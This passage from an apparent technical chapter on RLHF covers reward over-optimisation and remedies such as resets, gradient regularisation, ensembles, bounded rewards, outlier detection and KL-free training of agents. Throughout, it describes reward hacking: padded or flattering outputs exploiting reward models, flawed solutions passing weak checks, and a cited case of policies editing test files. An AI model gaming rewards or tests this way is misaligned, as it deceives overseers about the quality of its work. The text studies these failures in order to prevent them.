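π_k ∝ π_ref · exp( k · r/β )

The optimal policy after k rounds with resets at coefficient β is the same as for a single run with coefficient β/k. Five rounds at β = 0.3 should therefore produce the same policy as one long run at 0.06. When Ackermann and colleagues compared these two settings on Reddit summaries, the proxy rewards were similar after 1,200 steps, but the gold reward was much higher with resets.

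The table shows how often the policies' summaries beat the reference summaries in the same task, according to the gold reward model.

| Model | GRPO with a fixed reference model | GRPO with resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

The schedule of falling β described earlier was a control for this experiment on Pythia 1B. It beat a fixed β but did worse than resets. The team attributes this gap to resets keeping the policy close to a region where the reward model proved accurate in the previous round, while the schedule only weakens the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

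So a planned reduction in β can help. It differs from unplanned drift mainly in timing, since the penalty stays strong until the policy has had a full round to settle. With 200 steps per round, the schedule takes 800 steps to divide β by five. A controller that lowers β by 2% per update takes 80 steps, whether or not the policy has settled, and may continue to lower it.

Resets also have drawbacks. Longer rounds worked better, but rounds of 400 steps were too expensive for the team to use routinely. Each reset loosens the overall constraint and returns the KL reading to zero, so the log should also include the distance from the original model.

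### Gradient regularisation

Ackermann and colleagues attribute the success of resets to flatness, meaning that small changes to the policy's weights hardly alter the reward. They argue that real quality should change smoothly between similar responses, so a score that jumps between two near-identical ones is probably wrong. In the Pythia 1B runs, the gradient shrank late in each round, and the reward model's loss on the policy's current responses fell with it.

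Gradient regularisation aims for flat regions directly by maximising

J − γ ‖∇J‖²

where J is the average proxy reward, ∇J is its gradient with respect to the policy's weights, and γ here sets the strength of the regularisation. The code computes the gradient, shifts the weights slightly along it, computes the gradient again on the same responses, and uses the difference to correct the update. In one setup this raised the time for an update from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds. Generating the responses took 7.4 seconds, so the extra cost hardly mattered.

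The team then trained Qwen 2.5 models on general instructions and measured how often they beat reference answers.

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No regularisation | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| Reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Gradient regularisation did best at every size, while resets lost the advantage they had on summaries. The difference was larger on the mathematics task with a language model as judge. A 1.5B model that started at 37.5% accuracy fell to 1.9% without regularisation, but rose to 55.5% with a KL penalty and 67.8% with gradient regularisation.

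Several limitations weaken the evidence for the method's lead over the KL penalty. In the instruction task, GPT-4.1 Nano supplied both the training preferences and the final judgments. In the mathematics task, the team didn't tune β. All the runs used a variant of GRPO with the penalty in the loss, which can act differently from PPO's penalty in the reward. The theory also assumes continuous actions, whereas a language model chooses between discrete tokens. The method's known weakness is that it would encourage hacking in a flat region where the reward is wrong, and the small gradient there would look reassuring. A reward model that overrates every long answer might create such a region.

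### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble scores each response with several reward models, in the hope that they make different mistakes. The reward can be the average score, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement between the models. Three invented cases show when this helps.

| Response | Three scores | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
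| Exploits one model's error | 3.0, 0.2, 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Exploits a shared error | 3.0, 2.8, 3.1 | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Ranking by average score still favours the exploit in the second row, while ranking by lowest score rules it out. Neither method rules out the exploit in the third row. Coste and colleagues found that cautious ensembles reduced over-optimisation in PPO, and that adding a small KL penalty prevented it without lowering performance. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found that ensembles worked better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when only the fine-tuning differed. Some hacking remained even then, because all the members shared certain errors.

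An ensemble can also do worse than plain PPO, as averaging did in the worst-case-regret experiments.

### Bounding the reward

Fu and colleagues' remedy, called Preference as Reward (PAR), replaces the score with

σ( r − r_ref )

where r_ref is the score of a reference model's response to the same prompt. The result is the probability, according to the reward model, that people would prefer the policy's response. Going from 0 to 2 points above the reference raises it from 0.50 to 0.88, while the next 2 points add only 0.10. The policy therefore has little to gain from extreme scores.

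They compared PAR with other reward treatments in single-pass PPO runs. The win rates below are against the fine-tuned model, whose answers had an average length of 899, and the judge's results are corrected for length.

| Reward | Win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Unshaped | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| Normalised by running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% | 3,183 |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0.0% | 3,096 |
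| Reward model with length separated out | 0.0% | 3,672 |
| One reward model with the averaged weights of five | 60.7% | 1,073 |
| Rescaled between running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 |

The clipped reward probably failed because its upper limit rises with the running mean, which rises with the policy's scores. The policy trained with the reward model that was meant to ignore length produced the longest answers. When the team continued training with the three best methods for a second pass, only PAR kept its win rate.

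Part of PAR's advantage may come from a stronger effective KL penalty. All these runs used a low β of 0.005. The slope of σ is 0.25 at a score of 0, 0.10 at 2 and 0.018 at 4, so the equivalent β on the original reward rises from 0.02 to 0.05 to 0.28. Comparing PAR with an unshaped reward and a well-tuned β would show how much this matters, but these runs don't include that test.

The paper also proves that bounded rewards limit the variance of the returns, but with its discount factor of 0.999 the limit is one million, whereas the variance of a single score between 0 and 1 can't exceed 0.25. PAR did little to improve the quality of the best checkpoint. Its main benefit was keeping quality high for longer, so the exact stopping point mattered less. The reward levelled off during that period, which gives a usable signal to stop. PAR made little difference on Qwen3-4B-Base, which was stable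 without it.

### A reward model that flags outliers

Bounding a reward model's score doesn't change which features affect it. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) introduces InfoRM, a reward model designed to filter out irrelevant features such as length. InfoRM compresses each response into a noisy vector and computes the score from that vector. Training rewards correct predictions of people's choices and penalises the amount of information in the vector, so features that don't help predict preferences should drop out. InfoRM was about as accurate as a standard reward model on data similar to its training data. On RewardBench, which covers unfamiliar data, it raised accuracy with Llama 2 7B from 64.9% to 68.7%.

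Miao and colleagues noticed that hacked responses lay far from the fine-tuned model's responses in this compressed space. They measure how far with the Mahalanobis distance

D = √( (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ) )

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of s for the fine-tuned model's responses. It counts standard deviations while allowing for correlations between features. Subtracting a multiple of D from the reward gives an alternative to the KL penalty. For monitoring, the team counts the share of responses whose distance would have a probability below 1% if s followed a normal distribution. A healthy run should therefore stay near 1%. In runs with a standard reward model, the share was low at first and then rose sharply as hacking set in.

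The method was tested with PPO on four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, with GPT-4 as judge. For Llama 2 on helpfulness prompts, InfoRM with the distance penalty beat a standard reward model with a KL penalty in 66% of comparisons and lost in 10%. Without any penalty, InfoRM still allowed some hacking on harmlessness prompts. For Qwen 2.5, it lost 38% of comparisons on those prompts and won 30%, so the policy still needed a limit even with a better reward model.

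The detector works only with InfoRM, because outliers in a standard reward model's internal space don't reliably correspond to hacking. In the experiments, GPT-4 labelled responses as hacked if they were overly cautious, irrelevant, repetitive or padded. The experiments therefore don't show whether the detector catches persuasive errors that GPT-4 would miss. The detector could also miss flattery, because the fine-tuned model already flatters users often enough that such answers aren't outliers.

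### Fresh human labels

Fresh labels train the reward model to score the text that the policy now writes. People compare the policy's current responses, the team adds those comparisons to the training data and retrains the reward model, and PPO continues. Bai and colleagues updated their reward models and policies this way about once a week. Ziegler and colleagues got their best summarisation results by collecting labels during training, but they found the process hard to run and recommended collecting labels in large batches instead.

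Fresh labels are expensive, which Ackermann and colleagues give as the reason that teams turn to a KL penalty. They also can't remove an exploit that labelers reward, such as copying sentences into a summary. Before PPO resumes with each new reward model, the team should normalise the model's scores on the same fixed set of reference responses and train the critic alone for a while.

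## When do current training methods do without the critic or the KL penalty?

PPO's critic reduces noise in the updates, while its KL penalty limits how far the policy moves from the reference model, so a team can drop either one and keep the other. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) and GRPO replace the critic with comparisons between several responses to the same prompt. DPO has no reinforcement learning loop. Training on verifiable rewards, which come from a check such as a unit test, often omits the KL penalty.

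The table extends the earlier memory estimate for models of seven billion parameters to the other methods.

| Method | Critic | Reward model | Reference model | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO for RLHF | Yes | Yes | Yes | 252 GB |
| RLOO or GRPO with a KL penalty | No | Yes | Yes | 140 GB |
| DPO | No | No | Yes | 126 GB |
| GRPO on verifiable rewards, β = 0 | No | No | No | 112 GB |

### Replacing the critic with other samples

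REINFORCE is an older and simpler algorithm than PPO. It makes each response more or less likely in proportion to its reward minus a baseline. RLOO samples k responses to a prompt, and the baseline for each one is the average reward of the others. *Aligning to What?* (2025) gives the update as

(1/k) Σ_i [ R_i − (1/(k−1)) Σ_{j≠i} R_j ] ∇ log π(y_i|x)

R_i includes the KL penalty, so RLOO still uses the coefficient β. The baseline for a response doesn't depend on that response, which keeps the advantage estimate unbiased. RLOO treats the whole response as one action, so every token in it gets the same advantage.

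*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) argues that PPO is unnecessarily complicated for a pretrained language model, which already puts most of its probability on sensible text. In the paper's experiments, plain REINFORCE beat PPO's win rate by 3.2% to 20.3% on every combination of dataset and base model. RLOO also beat PPO, DPO and RAFT, which fine-tunes the policy on its highest-scoring samples.

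RLOO was less sensitive than RAFT to noise and to the strength of the KL penalty, β. That comparison doesn't show whether β is easier to choose with RLOO than with PPO. How far PPO trailed also depends on how well the team tuned it, since well-tuned PPO beat DPO in other studies.

GRPO uses the average of the whole group as its baseline and divides by the group's standard deviation:

A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

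Suppose four responses to one prompt score 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5. The mean is 1.0 and the standard deviation is 0.61.

| Score | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | +1.33 | +1.63 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.67 | −0.82 |
| 0.5 | −0.67 | −0.82 |

RLOO and GRPO look nearly the same here. But if the scores were 1.02, 1.00, 0.99 and 0.99, RLOO's advantages would be fifty times smaller, while GRPO's wouldn't change. With a learned reward model, gaps that small are probably mostly error, and GRPO would train on them as strongly as on large ones. PPO has a similar problem once the reward has stopped rising, if the code normalises advantages.

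Without a critic, the team doesn't have to choose a critic learning rate, starting point or λ, and critic error can't set off a collapse. Comparing responses to the same prompt also cancels any difference in the reward model's score level between prompts. But the team has to generate several responses per prompt, and the method doesn't credit tokens individually. Every token in a 1,000-token solution gets the same advantage, even if the solution goes wrong at token 200. This may be a small loss, since PPO's critics were so bad at crediting individual tokens on long mathematics problems.

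The reward model's errors remain, and both GRPO and PPO over-optimised in the experiments of Wang and colleagues described earlier. When each method's gold score peaked, the proxy score overstated the improvement by 1.53 points for GRPO and 1.15 for PPO. This difference between the methods may not carry over to larger models.

### Leaving out the reinforcement learning loop

DPO starts from the formula for the best policy, which can be rearranged to express the reward as β ln(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The reward model's training loss depends only on the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt, so that term cancels. The result is the DPO loss, which fits the policy directly to the comparisons. DPO has no separate reward whose scale could change, so the effective KL coefficient can't drift as it does in PPO.

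However, β in DPO gives much weaker protection than β in PPO. PPO computes its penalty on the policy's own samples, so the penalty rises when the policy starts to write unusual responses. The DPO loss depends only on the two responses in each comparison. The following example, with some numbers added, comes from Rafailov and colleagues. There are three possible responses, A, B and C. One labeler preferred A to B, another preferred B to A, and nobody judged C.

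| Policy | A | B | C | KL distance (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0 |
| After training | 1% | 1% | 98% | 3.7 |

Both policies have the same DPO loss for any β, because A and B are still equally likely. In PPO, the reward model would score C as soon as the policy sampled it, and the penalty for the move would be 3.7β. Rafailov and colleagues then trained a small recurrent network on a single comparison, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. All three moved a substantial share of the probability to sequences outside the data.

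The same team's language models showed the rise and fall in quality described earlier, and the 1B model began to over-optimise almost immediately. Gao and colleagues' formula for PPO fitted the win rates well, although a quadratic in the square root of the KL distance fitted about as well. Correcting the objective for response length didn't prevent over-optimisation, so length can't have been the only feature the policies exploited.

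DPO's training metrics also predict quality poorly. Within each model size, neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implied reward was clearly related to the win rate. DPO checkpoints therefore need held-out judgments as much as PPO checkpoints do.

### How β came to be zero

The main argument for the KL penalty is that a reward model becomes less accurate as the policy's outputs move away from the reference model's. This argument is much weaker with verifiable rewards, because a unit test doesn't become less accurate when a program differs from those the reference model writes. The penalty still requires memory and computation for the reference model, and it still discourages changes to the policy that would raise the reward.

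In his lecture for the RLHF Book, Lambert says that reasoning models often dropped the KL penalty to improve learning. Open-Reasoner-Zero, an open project from 2025, used plain PPO without the penalty but kept the critic. DAPO, a variant of GRPO from the same year, uses neither a critic nor a KL penalty. Lambert also shows a GRPO run on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model with the KL coefficient β set to 0. Over about a million episodes, the reward climbed while the KL distance rose and then fluctuated, and he calls this a healthy curve.

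A policy trained without a KL penalty doesn't necessarily move far from the original model. Lambert cites *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2026), which found that reinforcement learning tends to reach policies close to the original model among those that solve a new task. Reinforcement learning trains on the policy's own samples, so it mostly strengthens behaviour that was already fairly likely. How much the models forgot depended closely on their KL distance from the original model, measured on the new task, with an R² of 0.96.

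This tendency gives little protection when the reward is wrong, because the policy that wrote gibberish in Ziegler and colleagues' experiments had also learned from its own samples.

According to the lecture, several 2026 recipes for training agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools) leave out the KL penalty. GLM-5's recipe drops it to speed up improvement. Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 use neither a KL penalty nor a reference policy. We can't tell from either case how the same model would have turned out with a small β.

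The TMax project did make that comparison. In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained open models of 2 to 27 billion parameters to complete tasks in a computer terminal, using 13,565 generated tasks with automatic checks. The 9B model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of such tasks, rose from 20.5% to 29.6%. Lambert, a member of the team, says a small KL penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe omits it (β = 0).

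Dropping the KL penalty makes sense given how the team selected its models. They evaluated each run every 100 steps and reported the checkpoint that scored best on a separate, lighter benchmark. If a run collapses at step 400, the team loses computing time but can still use the checkpoint from step 300. In effect, they replaced the penalty with early stopping, which is practical when a benchmark can measure real success with little compute.

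On hard tasks, GRPO-style training also gets no signal from some prompts, because every advantage is zero when all the responses to a prompt fail. Ivison and colleagues found that this happened about 40% of the time, even with 32 responses per prompt. They discarded such groups and sampled more to fill each batch.

### Distance from the sampler

Runs without a KL penalty still have to limit how far the policy in training moves from the version that generated the samples. Lambert argues that for agents this gap now causes more failures than distance from the starting model. Agent tasks can take more than 20 turns, and the trainer may update the weights before a response is finished. The generation and training software also compute slightly different probabilities, as described earlier. In the TMax runs, instability increased beyond 10 turns and was absent below five.

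PPO limits this gap with the clip on ρ, the ratio of a token's current probability π to its probability μ when sampled. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, propose a different test, called Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO). It estimates the divergence D between the two distributions at each position, and removes a token from the update if two conditions hold:

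- D is above a threshold δ.
- The update would move the token's probability further from μ.

Computing D over the whole vocabulary would take too much memory. The simplest approximation groups all tokens except the sampled one into a single alternative, so the total variation distance is |π − μ|. The following table compares the two tests using invented probabilities, with ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.1.

| | Rare token | Common token |
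|---|---|---|
| Advantage | Positive | Negative |
| Probability when sampled, μ | 0.0001 | 0.99 |
| Current probability, π | 0.0003 | 0.80 |
| Ratio ρ | 3.0 | 0.81 |
| Absolute change | 0.0002 | 0.19 |
| PPO | Stops the increase | Allows a further decrease |
| DPPO | Allows a further increase | Stops the decrease |

The rare token's probability has tripled, but the policy will still hardly ever generate it. The common token's ratio is within PPO's limit even though the combined probability of all other tokens has risen from 1% to 20%. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) points out that clipping the ratio therefore restricts rare tokens too much, which limits exploration, and common tokens too little, which harms stability. When a token's probability is tiny, a small numerical disagreement between the two programs can also produce a large ratio.

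Qi and colleagues report that DPPO trained faster and more stably than GRPO. TMax used DPPO, but its runs still often collapsed after 300 steps. The team made three further changes, including keeping the model's output layer in 32-bit precision, which reduced the disagreement between the programs, and using larger groups.

They also made the agent's sandboxes more reliable, and were surprised that this could turn a collapse at 300 steps into smooth training to 1,000. An unreliable sandbox can fail a correct solution, so noisy rewards probably caused some of the instability.

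Like PPO's clip, DPPO limits each update but not total drift. It can make training without a KL penalty more stable, but it doesn't limit reward hacking.

### Can a policy hack a verifiable reward?

A check can accept flawed solutions, such as a program that passes the visible tests but fails on other inputs, or a solution that reaches the right number by invalid reasoning. Ivison and colleagues used a language model to review their terminal tasks, and it flagged 76.4% for checks too weak to enforce a correct solution and 10.9% for leaking the answer at the start.

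After the same model repaired the tasks, training on them gave a score of 65.6% on the lighter benchmark, compared with 59.8% before. The gain on Terminal-Bench 2.1 was 2.3 points, which is within the noise. The team thinks the repairs removed shortcuts but didn't count how often the policies used them.

In theory, a pass-or-fail reward is safer than a learned score in one respect. Suppose the reference model gives a right answer 40% of the time, a wrong answer that the check accepts 10% of the time, and a rejected answer otherwise. With a KL penalty of coefficient β, the best policy multiplies the probability of both kinds of accepted answer by exp(1/β) before rescaling, so right answers remain four times as likely as wrongly accepted ones.

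| | Right answer | Accepted wrong answer | Rejected answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| Best policy at β = 0.3 | 77% | 19% | 3% |
| Limit as β approaches 0 | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The wrong answer becomes twice as common as β falls, but it stays at a fifth of accepted answers because a pass-or-fail check gives every accepted answer the same reward. In the earlier example, the learned score rewarded the exploit more than an honest answer, so the exploit came to dominate as β fell.

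Real training doesn't follow this formula exactly, because all prompts share the same weights. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) studied the effect of this sharing in a model small enough that they could compute every probability. The model has 101,706 parameters and answers each of 64 single-digit multiplication problems with one of 100 two-digit strings. For each problem, the check accepts the correct product and one wrong string. The researchers varied how many problems had the same accepted wrong string, which leaves the check's error rate unchanged.

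Before reinforcement learning, the model was right 44% of the time, and about 13% of its accepted answers were wrong. The results below are averages over ten seeds, without a KL penalty.

| Accepted wrong string | Wrong share of accepted answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Different for every problem | 2.5% | 97.4% |
| The same for all 64 problems | 16.0% | 84.0% |

If "47" is an accepted answer to only one problem, the model is penalised whenever it writes "47" on the other 63. Because all the problems share the same weights, these penalties also make "47" less likely on the problem where it is accepted. When "47" is accepted on every problem, no penalty makes it less likely. Giving each problem its own copy of the model removed the difference, which is good evidence for this explanation.

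The 16.0% average isn't clearly above the starting level, because one seed collapsed and the others varied widely. With a learning rate three times higher, or with ordinary GRPO sampling, the shared wrong answer did come to make up much of the accepted output.

Li and colleagues then added a KL penalty in the case where every problem had its own wrong string. Raising β to 0.3 returned the share of accepted answers that were wrong to its starting level and cut accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821. The penalty kept that mix of right and wrong answers close to the reference model's, while training without it would have corrected the mix. The penalty would help in a run where training made the mix worse. So a KL penalty can do harm under verifiable rewards, even when the policy could exploit the check.

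They also compared two repairs to the check, each of which removed the same number of errors. Removing the wrong answer shared by all the problems led to higher accuracy than removing the scattered ones, by 8 points at the lower learning rate and 38 points at the higher one. The reward was at least 0.973 in every case, so the problem would not have been visible in the training log. When auditing a check, it is therefore worth looking first for wrong answers that the model already gives to many prompts.

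This model is tiny and gives two-digit answers, and the researchers planted the exploits through its earlier training. Evidence from larger models is mixed. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye in which verifier noise of up to 20% lowered validation reward by at most one point. They also cite Khalifa and colleagues (2026), who found that reinforcement learning amplified a hack when the earlier training data contained only a trace of it.

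The disagreement might be explained by whether the same error can be exploited across tasks. The hack in Khalifa and colleagues' study was to edit the test file, which works on every task, whereas an error in one program's tests helps only on that program. Nobody has yet tested this explanation on a real language model.

### Where learned reward models remain

Unit tests cannot check whether an answer is helpful, a summary is well judged or a reply has the right tone, so teams still train for these goals on human preferences or another model's judgments. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes that models trained only with supervised fine-tuning generally do worse than those that also go through reward modelling and reinforcement learning.

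That overview also describes GRPO as needing no learned reward model, which is true only if something else supplies the reward. GRPO can compare scores from any source, including a learned reward model.

Verifiable and learned rewards aren't always easy to tell apart. If a language model decides whether a free-form answer matches the reference answer, the reward is a learned score even if it is only pass or fail. Li and colleagues cite work showing that such judges can accept meaningless symbols or a generic opening line. Kimi K3's training also includes a generative reward model, a language model that evaluates responses, so a recipe without the KL penalty can still include rewards that aren't verifiable. A team that copies β = 0 from a mathematics recipe into training with a learned judge needs some other limit on the run, such as early stopping based on held-out human ratings.
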